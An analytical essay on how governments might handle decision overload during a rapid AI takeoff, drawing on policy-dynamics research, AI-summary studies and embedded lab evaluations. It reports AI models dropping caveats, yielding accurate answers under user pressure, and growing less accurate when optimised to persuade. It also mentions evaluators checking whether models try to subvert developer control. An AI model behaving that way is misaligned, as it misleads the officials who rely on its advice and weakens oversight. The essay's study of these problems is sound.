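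Jones and Baumgartner explain this pattern by attention. A programme drifts while senior people are looking elsewhere, then changes abruptly when they turn to it. In their example of a sudden turn, policymakers had plenty of information about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes such a burst in federal crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime rose together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The budget figures measure how much policy changed, not whether it improved, and wars or recessions can also cause large jumps. Still, they are strong evidence that governments do not always move at the pace of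 their ordinary schedules.

Attention can also arrive too late. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, calls February 2020 "a lost month". The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the cabinet did not meet during that month's school half-term break and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency committee meetings. Once the danger was plain, the government moved fast, from voluntary restrictions on 16 March to a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett gives a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. If events had moved ten times as fast, that week would have been about 17 hours.

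Hallett found that the government's scientific advisers had given high-quality advice at extreme speed, so it is not obvious that more analysis would have helped. More attention would not have been enough either, because the inquiry also blames poor testing, false assurances that the country was well prepared, and a toxic culture at the centre of government. By the autumn of 2020 nobody could have overlooked the pandemic, yet several governments were late again. Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown.

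When several crises arrive together, officials must divide their time among them. Suppose the official with nine hours a week for strategic questions can find forty in an emergency by cancelling everything else. Five crises would then get eight hours each, still far more than the 52 minutes an ordinary question gets. On these figures, one official could cope with a handful of crises at once.

Cabinets and legislatures probably couldn't divide their time so neatly. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors describe Congress and the president as taking up the most prominent issues one or a few at a time, which fits Simon's account of how governments handle important new policies. Many takeoff crises would be new and would cut across departments, so they would tend to go to the top of government. Getting a hearing there is only a first step. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*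 (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that institutional friction, meaning resistance from rules and procedures, was greater in the later stages of policymaking than in the earlier ones in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Ten crises might all get hearings in the same month and still have to compete for a place in the next budget.

Time spent on one emergency is taken from other work, often work that would have prevented the next one. From 2018 British civil servants had to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The BBC's Jim Reed reports in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* that almost 20 strands of pandemic planning in the Department of Health slowed, paused or stopped as a result, and that the board responsible for pandemic flu readiness did not meet for a year up to November 2019. The pandemic began within weeks, and the no-deal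 exit never happened. Concentrating attention therefore works for crises that have already reached senior decision-makers, but if crises came in rapid succession, nobody would be left to prepare for the next one.

### Plans made beforehand

Decision-makers can do some of the thinking before time is short. None of the four governments in the United Kingdom had planned for a compulsory lockdown, and when they imposed one, none had a strategy for ending it. Hallett concluded that they should have worked out both from the outset. The governments planned their exit from the 2021 lockdown more effectively, and when a new variant appeared that spring, they delayed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated.

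A plan made in advance cuts the time an office needs for a decision once it reaches the queue. Suppose an office works 40 hours a week, has plans for half of its decisions, and takes one hour to put a plan into effect instead of the eight it needs for a decision without one. It can settle almost nine decisions a week instead of five, which would be ample for a modest acceleration. If forty arrive each week, the office can keep up only if plans cover more than 93 per cent of them, even if each plan takes only half an hour to put into effect.

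Nobody could plan for that large a share of a real takeoff. Forethought's thought experiment is discouraging, because many of the century's most important developments were impossible to foresee in 1925, even for somebody who tried hard. Plans can also clash when crises coincide, for example if two plans rely on the same engineers. A plan for the wrong emergency may even do harm. Britain's pandemic planning was flawed, and believing it was sound helped delay the response.

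Even so, plans work better than concentration when many crises happen at once, because a department can write twenty plans in a quiet year and keep them until it needs them. This is a good use of inference, since AI systems can draft plans for unlikely events that no human team would have time to consider. Officials still have to absorb each plan, but they can do so while they have time and compute is cheaper than it would be in a takeoff.

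Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. Cotra expects that sounding the alarm would otherwise take a society-wide debate, and likens it to the weeks of argument after Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024. Four weeks of argument would use up about a twelfth of a twelve-month takeoff. An agreed trigger would avoid that delay only if outsiders could tell when developers had reached it, so Cotra wants companies to report how much of their code AI systems both write and review.

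Some preparation has to come early because it takes years at any speed. Cotra's examples are stockpiling protective equipment and getting people used to the idea of a treaty between the United States and China. Other agreements become harder to reach once a takeoff is under way. Both countries might promise today that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits, but once one has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise.

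### Slowing the takeoff

Cotra would go further and slow the takeoff itself. If there were clear signs that a twelve-month takeoff was about to begin, Cotra would vote to stretch it to ten years or more, preferring a gradual advance to a long pause followed by a sudden jump.

Slowing the takeoff is the only one of these replies that helps with every crisis at once. If a takeoff brought forty decisions a week to an office that can settle five, making it last ten times as long would cut the number to four a week, and the average decision would take a week. Even a small delay can matter to an office near its limit. Stretching a takeoff from twelve months to fourteen would reduce 4.9 decisions a week to 4.2 and cut the long-run average time per decision from ten weeks to just over one. For the office with forty a week, the same two months would barely help, because 34 a week would still arrive.

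Getting anyone to slow the fastest period of a takeoff is difficult. Forethought describes three ways it could be slowed. The leading country could build up a large lead and use it to proceed more carefully. Governments could require safety tests before developers release their models, though this would probably need an international agreement, because countries without such rules would otherwise gain an advantage. Or developers could speed up now, so that the takeoff begins earlier and fewer easy improvements in software remain for its fastest phase. Speeding up now would lower the peak rate of progress but leave less time to write plans before the takeoff starts.

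The decision to slow AI down also has to wait for leaders' attention. Several governments would have to agree, probably while their leaders were dealing with the first effects of the takeoff, so it is a strong candidate for a plan agreed in advance. Governments can also postpone particular decisions without slowing AI. Forethought's example is an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being. Making that one decision now would postpone many others until people have better advice.

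## Summaries and dialogue as ways to save attention

A good summary lets officials learn more about a decision without postponing it to get more time. If an AI system can condense its thousand memos on export controls into one page, and more compute makes that page better, premise 4 is wrong. But this reply works only if the page accurately reflects the analysis and officials have good reason to believe so.

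### Simon's rule for saving attention

The blog post *Information and Attention* reprints a test from Simon's 1971 essay for any system of this kind. A computer or a new office reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it sends out less information than it receives in their place. In Simon's words, it must be a system that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". He complained that designers usually start with the information a system will supply, and he wanted them to start with how much it will keep away from people.

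An AI briefing tool saves attention only if it replaces reading that somebody would otherwise have done, however many pages it condenses. Suppose an official spends an hour a day reading six memos. A tool that replaces them with a five-minute page saves 55 minutes. If the tool instead condenses a thousand AI-written memos that nobody would have opened, and the official still reads the usual six, it adds five minutes. Sending the page to thirty colleagues adds another two and a half hours of reading across the department, which may well be worthwhile but doesn't save attention.

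Simon's rule sets no limit on how much a tool may listen and think, provided that what reaches the official stays short.

### What a summary has to leave out

A one-page summary can't hold everything in a thousand pages, so its writer has to treat most of the detail as unimportant. For an official deciding only whether to impose controls, a single word would be a perfect summary if it always led to the choice the official would have made after reading everything. The same word would be almost useless to a colleague who has to decide how strict the controls should be or explain them to an ally.

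Suppose an AI system spends the night on the export controls and produces 200 pages. Its main finding is that tighter controls would set back a rival's military AI programme by a year. On page 140, it adds that this will happen only if two allied countries that make similar chips tighten their own rules, and it puts the chance of that at 30 per cent. The official scores a year's delay at 10 points, doing nothing at 0, and tightening without the allies at −6, because domestic firms would lose sales and the rival would buy elsewhere.

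The one-page brief reports the year's delay and leaves out the condition. The official expects a gain of 10 and tightens the controls. With the condition on the page, the official would have worked out

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.2

and left the controls alone. A sentence that takes ten seconds to read would have reversed the choice.

Whether that sentence belongs on the page depends on the official as well as on the analysis. With these values, tightening is worthwhile if the allies' chance of joining is above 37.5 per cent. If the system had put the chance at 60 per cent, the official would have tightened either way, and the brief could safely have dropped the condition. An official who cared little about lost sales, and scored tightening alone at −1, would need a chance of only about 9 per cent. A diplomat whose job is to win over the two allies needs to know about the condition more than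 anything else in the 200 pages. A system can't select which sentences to keep without information about both who will read the brief and what they stand to lose.

Choosing which conditions to show an official is a good use for extra inference. A system that knows the official's options and values can remove each condition in turn, work out the recommendation again, and keep the conditions whose removal changes it. An analysis with 300 conditions needs 300 runs, and testing every pair needs another 44,850. All of these runs might add only three sentences to what the official reads.

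Conditions also get lost in stages. One AI system may summarise the sources, another may condense the summaries, and a private secretary may shorten the result for the minister. If each of the three keeps a given condition 90 per cent of the time, the condition reaches the minister 73 per cent of the time. The loss can begin before the first summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) finds that in some fields a language model rates a paper's main result as stronger when it reads the abstract than when it reads the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but tools that cannot open the full text must rely on the abstract.

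Caulfield recounts that at the 1971 session where Simon spoke, Karl Deutsch recommended some redundancy, so that a single bottleneck could not stop important information. If two summarisers each dropped a condition one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would drop it one time in a hundred. But two copies of the same model would tend to drop the same conditions. Somebody also has to compare the two summaries, and unless another AI system does it, the official has twice as much to read.

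### How faithful AI summaries are

The condition on page 140 limits a broad claim, and AI summaries often omit such limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they were based on. They checked whether the summaries turned results about the people in a study into claims about people in general, past tense into present, or findings into recommendations. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide in its summary as an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease.

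Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models' summaries with expert summaries of the same medical articles, written for a digest read by doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Summaries by the Claude models, which were not part of that comparison, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

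Many of these changes are harmless. Few readers would be misled by a change from "was associated" to "is associated", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not test whether the broader claims were false. The change most likely to mislead an official is from a finding to a recommendation, but the four older models made it less than 4 per cent of the time when simply asked to summarise an abstract.

Newer models still leave things out. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from very long documents to European Union laws. In blind comparisons, readers preferred the human summary 66 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude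 Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

The models were least reliable on claims that required reasoning or synthesis, which make up most of a strategic brief. They also compressed less than people did and kept closer to the order of the source, whereas a human summariser is more willing to move an important point from page 140 to the top of the brief. But no person can condense a thousand memos in a morning, so without an AI summary the official would often have no summary at all.

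Medicine has the widest range of measurements. *CARE* (2026) cites studies in which medical summaries omitted 3 to 4 per cent of the important content in controlled settings and 47 per cent in assessments of whole patient visits. An error rate therefore means little unless it comes from the same kind of document and uses the same definition of an error. As a partial remedy, *CARE* describes software that shows the doctor important sentences from the source that are probably missing from the summary. The software limits the share of real omissions it fails to catch and adds as little reading as it can. In the export example, such software might have printed the sentence about the allies under the brief.

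In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models summarise each of 200 clinical trials separately for doctors, patients and the bodies that pay for treatment. The most common fault in the 1,800 summaries was a claim that the trial did not support, rather than an omission. Connecting the system to a database of medical research raised its faithfulness score by only 0.013.

AI assistants have a harder task when they must also find the sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers to questions about the news, which the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per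 cent had significant problems of accuracy and 14 per cent lacked important context.

The assistants did much worse on harder questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Strategic questions are much more like the trade war question. The journalists work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which may have made them strict. Even so, the BBC's own journalists found significant problems in 37 per cent of answers, down from 51 per cent in an earlier round.

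More recent tests have had similarly mixed results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked their answers to 22 of them for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the misinformation that surrounds some of the more sensitive topics. But several models described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, which is the same kind of mistake as in the export brief.

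An official who avoids AI summaries may rely on a worse source instead. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test of chatbots and search engines using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, perhaps because they have to be cheap and almost instant.

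### Trials in government

Government departments have tried using AI to summarise their own paperwork. In an early trial in 2024, an Australian financial regulator had Llama 2, a model from the previous year, summarise public submissions. Assessors who did not know which summaries were written by humans scored the human ones at 81 per cent and the AI ones at 47 per cent, according to interest.co.nz. Riotact (2024) reports that the assessors expected AI summaries to create more work, because someone would have to check them.

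British asylum caseworkers, who often have to read interview transcripts of 50 pages or more, had a better experience later that year. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. This was a saving of 32 per cent, which implies they took about 49 minutes instead of 72. A sample of decisions showed no change in quality.

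But the 23 minutes do not include the time specialists spent checking every summary before a caseworker saw it. The specialists removed 9 per cent of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, 77 per cent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought they contained the right amount of information. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

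Much larger savings are possible when officials need only the general drift of many documents. The tool PlanAI summarised three planning consultations about 70 times as fast as people did by hand, in 16 minutes rather than 18.5 hours, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). The ministry, which funded the tool, praises the summaries but gives no figures for their accuracy, and planners in five more authorities were still checking them in February 2026. A related tool summarises each comment as a member of the public submits it and lets that person correct the summary. This check takes none of officials' time, and the person making it knows exactly what the comment was meant to say.

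*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the British government's Incubator for AI, gives more detailed figures for a tool that sorts consultation responses by theme. It covers 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits. Reviewers left the tool's choice of themes unchanged 73 per cent of the time. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the tool and a reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers.

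The reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. When they changed it, they added a theme about three times as often as they removed one, so its errors were again mostly omissions. These errors moved the common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average, which is reassuring for a minister who wants to know what most people think. But the ranking test ignored themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, so it offers less reassurance to a minister who needs the single response that points out a flaw in the policy.

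The median review lasted 19 seconds, and at that rate the 70,738 responses that one person reviewed would take about 370 hours to check.

Saving time on a first draft can create work later. In a 2024 exercise for two British departments, two researchers reviewed the evidence on the same question, one of them with AI tools. Behavioural Insights Team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* reports that the AI-assisted review took 23 per cent less time overall. But its draft was weaker and needed 27.5 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 for the other, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025). The two reviews cited 38 sources between them, and only four appeared in both. Because there was only one researcher on each side, it is impossible to tell how much AI contributed to these differences. Two people working without it might have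 chosen different sources too.

In a pilot for the Foreign Office, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026, *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews*) similarly found that AI tools were most useful for getting to know a subject and less good at producing reliable, verifiable information quickly. The fieldwork ended in March 2025, so the tools were well behind those of late 2026.

The clearest sign of progress is GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers the public's questions from official guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent over the life of the project, and credits the organisation's data scientists and better underlying models. Most of the remaining errors were incomplete answers. The newest models were more powerful but slower, and the team accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds in return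 for accuracy. This is a small, real example of an organisation taking longer over each answer to give the reader a better one. However, the questions were about matters such as tax and visas, where the guidance already contains the right answer.

### Conversation instead of a page

A system writing a brief has to predict what the reader will need, but in a conversation the reader can ask. Suppose an analysis has 30 conditions and an official cares about three, but the system doesn't know which three. Reading all 30 at ten seconds each takes five minutes. Asking three questions and reading the answers might take one minute. The official in the export example would only have needed to ask what the year's delay depended on.

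This helps only if the official thinks of the question. The system can partly make up for this by asking its own questions, as GOV.UK Chat now does when a request is ambiguous. If it asked how much the official minds lost sales and whether the allies have agreed to anything, the answers would show that page 140 should come first.

The best evidence that conversation can help people absorb more comes from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a randomised trial with 194 students over two weeks. Each student learned one topic from a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a class with experienced instructors. Students learned significantly more with the tutor, with a median gain about twice as large. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class, so they learned nearly two and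 a half times as much per minute. If briefings worked as well, an official could absorb in nine hours a week what would otherwise take about 22.

They probably wouldn't. The tutor taught settled physics to students preparing for an exam, and instructors had supplied it with their own feedback notes. KQED reports that it also encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, and that the Harvard researchers warned against unguided use of ChatGPT, which lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. A minister who wants an answer by noon may have little patience for this. The method suits background knowledge better, such as how chip factories work, which an official can learn in a quiet month and use in many later decisions.

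Conversation may also help with people who read the evidence but hardly change their minds, as many of Vivalt and Coville's participants did. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite experiments suggesting that language models already influence political beliefs. In one of these, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them for three rounds, responding to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fact-checker found nearly all of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

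In a larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than a short written message did. Training the models to persuade, or telling them to pack their arguments with facts, made them more persuasive. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

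Officials who hear twenty factual claims from an AI system in ten minutes can't check them, and the number of claims may be part of what persuades them. An official who comes away convinced has therefore learned little about whether the system was right. A developer that judged its briefing tool by how often officials took its advice would risk training it to persuade them whether or not it was right. Scoring the tool on questions with known answers would be safer.

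An official can also persuade the AI system. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers UNESCO-backed research in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. This is a serious fault in an adviser to powerful people. An official who dislikes the sentence on page 140 could argue with the system until it agreed that the allies were likely to join, then treat its agreement as a second opinion.

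### From reading to trusting

An official who reads a one-page summary of a 200-page report can't notice that page 140 undermines page 1, and has to trust that the summary leaves out nothing important. Marchal and colleagues observe that nobody has the time to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. Ministers, for example, already rely on one-page notes by civil servants they have known for years.

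The EBU and BBC report that just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Links to the sources help only readers who follow them, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that just one in four ChatGPT users say they do.

Whether it is sensible to trust summaries without checking them depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If asylum caseworkers had used every summary without the specialists' check, they would have saved 23 minutes a case and relied on a faulty summary in 9 per cent of cases, which is a little over four hours saved for each faulty summary. That would be worthwhile if the fault led only to a clumsy paragraph, but not if it sent somebody back to a country where they faced torture.

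Trust also determines how much an official gains from better analysis. Suppose the official's own estimate has an expected squared error of 100, the analysis has an error of *E*, and the two errors are independent. If the official gives the analysis a weight of *w* and their own view the rest, the error of the combined estimate is

(1 − *w*)² × 100 + *w*² × *E*.

| Error of the analysis | Official gives it a weight of one half | Official gives it a weight of four fifths | Official gives it the best possible weight |
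|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 125 | 260 | 80 |
| 100 | 50 | 68 | 50 |
| 25 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 25 | 4 | 0 |

A cautious official who always gives the analysis half the weight gets a quarter of the benefit of any improvement in it, because *w*² is a quarter. An official who gives it four fifths of the weight gets nearly two thirds of the benefit, but does far worse than with no analysis if its error turns out to be 400.

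Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. Extra inference that makes a short answer more accurate helps even an official who only half trusts it, and extra inference can also be used to find the conditions that would change the decision. The premise still holds for improvements that the reader cannot see. A page that took a thousand hours of computing looks the same as one that took a minute, and if the official gives both the same weight, much of the benefit is lost. The official can safely give the better page more weight only after verifying it, which takes hours that the official was trying to save.

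## Delegation to trusted intermediaries

An official who lacks the time to verify an analysis can ask somebody else to do it. Ministers have private offices, legislators have staff, and company boards have auditors. If the official can trust such an intermediary, premise 2 is false. Ten advisers, each spending 17 hours, could read all thousand memos on export controls in a week, and the official might need ten minutes to hear their conclusion.

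In return, the official gives up some control over the decision. The amount depends on how well informed the official remains and how closely the intermediary's goals match the official's.

### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A president has formal authority over the whole executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions.

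In their model, a boss and a subordinate (here a minister and an adviser) face several options and at first know nothing about any of them. At least one option would be very bad, so a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than guess. The minister studies the question and learns everything about it with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser does the same with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort.

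If the minister is informed, the minister picks the best option, which is worth *B*. If only the adviser is informed, the adviser recommends whichever option the adviser likes most, and the minister approves it because the alternative is to do nothing. On average that option is worth *αB* to the minister, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their aims agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The minister's expected gain is therefore

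*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − (cost of the minister's effort).

The minister always has formal authority, but the adviser has real authority when only the adviser is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

The minister also gains less from studying a question when the adviser probably knows the answer and wants the same result. An attentive minister, in turn, discourages the adviser from studying it, because the minister is likely to know enough to overrule the advice.

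Overload makes each question harder for the minister to study. The minister therefore learns less and the adviser gets their way more often, which leads the adviser to work harder. The table shows this for a simple case in which the effort required rises with the square of the probability of becoming informed, and overload doubles the effort the minister needs. In the last two rows, an AI adviser has so much compute that it is always informed.

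| Adviser | Minister | Minister decides | Adviser decides | Nothing happens | Value to minister (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, *α* = 0.7 | Normal load | 43% | 30% | 28% | 63 |
| Human, *α* = 0.7 | Overloaded | 16% | 64% | 20% | 60 |
| Human, *α* = 0.3 | Normal load | 59% | 15% | 26% | 64 |
| Human, *α* = 0.3 | Overloaded | 27% | 48% | 25% | 41 |
| AI, *α* = 0.7 | Overloaded | 10% | 90% | 0% | 73 |
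| AI, *α* = 0.3 | Overloaded | 23% | 77% | 0% | 46 |

(The costs are 0.75*E*²*B* for the minister, or twice that under overload, and *e*²*b*/1.8 for a human adviser, where *b* is what the adviser gains from getting their way. The last column leaves out the minister's effort.)

With an adviser who mostly shares the minister's aims, overload does little harm. The minister masters far fewer questions, but the value of the decisions falls only from 63 to 60. With an adviser whose aims differ more, the value falls by over a third, to 41. The AI adviser improves both results, but raises the second only to 46. Inference can make an adviser better informed, but it doesn't by itself bring the adviser's aims closer to the minister's.

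Aghion and Tirole show that a well-run organisation always overloads its bosses to some extent. When a boss is plainly too busy to interfere, subordinates have a reason to work things out for themselves. A promise to take the afternoon off would be less convincing, because the boss could always come back to the office. Some of the shortage of attention at the top may therefore be useful.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the minister starts checking only after the adviser has made a recommendation, and each day of checking is a day without the benefits of acting. If future benefits count as much as present ones, the minister should approve at once when

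*α* / (1 − *α*) ≥ *λ* × *T*,

where *T* is the number of days for which the decision matters and *λ* is the initial chance per day that checking will reveal the truth. Suppose *λ* is 10 per cent. With an *α* of 0.7, the minister should approve without checking anything that matters for 23 days or less. With an *α* of 0.3, the limit is about four days. If a takeoff cuts the useful life of a decision from 200 days to 20, a minister who would once have checked a fairly trusted adviser will now just sign. A minister who starts to study the question before the advice arrives can avoid this, as can a thesis examiner who doesn't wait for the finished thesis.

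The model assumes that the adviser's favourite option is, at worst, useless to the minister. If an adviser might recommend something disastrous, the minister can no longer safely approve advice without checking it. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates whose aims differ from the boss's may withhold information, because a better-informed boss would overrule them more often. The minister then can't rely on the adviser to help check the advice.

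### Which problems reach the top

A good intermediary also has to know which questions to pass upwards. Garicano (2000) explains in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* why organisations form layers. Finding the right person for each problem takes effort, so ordinary workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) adds that this arrangement is best when the work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot write down.

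An office like this could cope with a takeoff that brought it forty decisions a week if only four of them were hard. Its staff could settle the other thirty-six and leave the four to the minister, who can settle five a week. But the staff would have to recognise the hard ones. If they missed one in ten, about twenty a year would never reach the minister.

Garicano's hierarchy fits a law firm better than a government, because ministers usually know less about a subject than their advisers. Hard decisions go to ministers because they have the authority to choose between, say, an ally's interests and a domestic industry's. If rank depended only on knowledge, the most capable AI system would eventually be at the top, and officials would send it the problems they couldn't solve.

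*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) works out when a firm should let AI answer workers' questions in place of human experts. One condition is that the AI's error rate is below

1 − *t*ᵥ / *t*꜀,

where *t*ᵥ is the time needed to verify an AI answer and *t*꜀ the time needed to consult a human expert. The reasoning is simple. Somebody has to check every AI answer, and after a wrong one the worker has to ask a person anyway. If a consultation takes an hour and a check takes 15 minutes, the AI saves time even if it is wrong in up to three quarters of cases. If a check takes 54 minutes, the AI has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. If checking takes as long as asking, even a perfect AI saves nothing. (The AI must also be able to handle a wide enough range of questions.)

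The formula assumes that the check catches every mistake, which is realistic for a broken spreadsheet but much less so for a forecast of how China will respond to sanctions.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies began experimenting with this kind of delegation in late 2026. In October, Anthropic started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members got company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore see the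 material and report their conclusions to the public, who would need an intermediary here even if they had unlimited time to read.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this, listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

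Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the recipient can verify it at once and "soft" if the recipient can only treat it as a suggestion. METR saw harder information than outsiders did, but passed on information that was softer than what it saw. Readers are delegating to METR because they have to trust its judgement, and they know roughly how much of the evidence is missing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

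Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

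Others doubt that such evaluators can be a real check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR lacks the independence and staff for that role, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

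Gyges is right that a bank supervisor has legal authority and METR does not. But delegation can save the public's attention as long as the evaluator reports honestly, even if it cannot give orders. The social ties are therefore the more serious objection, because they affect whether people should believe the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

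### Human and AI advisers compared

Human advisers can't match AI systems on capacity or speed. Apollo's six evaluators will put in roughly 4,000 hours over four months, by which time a twelve-month takeoff would be a third over. An AI system could read a thousand memos in minutes, and anyone with more compute could run more copies of it.

The biases of human and AI advisers are harder to compare. Human advisers have careers and friends to protect, and Vivalt and Coville found that they tend to be overconfident. An AI adviser may favour its developer's interests or tell officials what they like to hear. But its biases are easier to measure because, as Lukas Finnveden points out in his essay for Forethought, people can control what information an AI system has seen and repeat an experiment exactly. An auditor could ask it the same question a hundred times and change only the name of the company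 that stands to gain, which a senior official would not tolerate. However, departments that all use one AI model may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas separate human advisers make different mistakes.

Accountability is a reason to delegate to people rather than to AI systems. A parliament can summon a human adviser and a minister can dismiss one, so advisers have reason to be careful. Nobody can punish an AI system in the same sense, so the blame falls on its developer or on the official who relied on it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that as AI does more of the work, much of the profit will go to those who accept liability for the results. Accepting liability could work for a bridge design, where an insurer can estimate the likely loss, but it is hard to imagine anyone insuring a government against a bad China policy.

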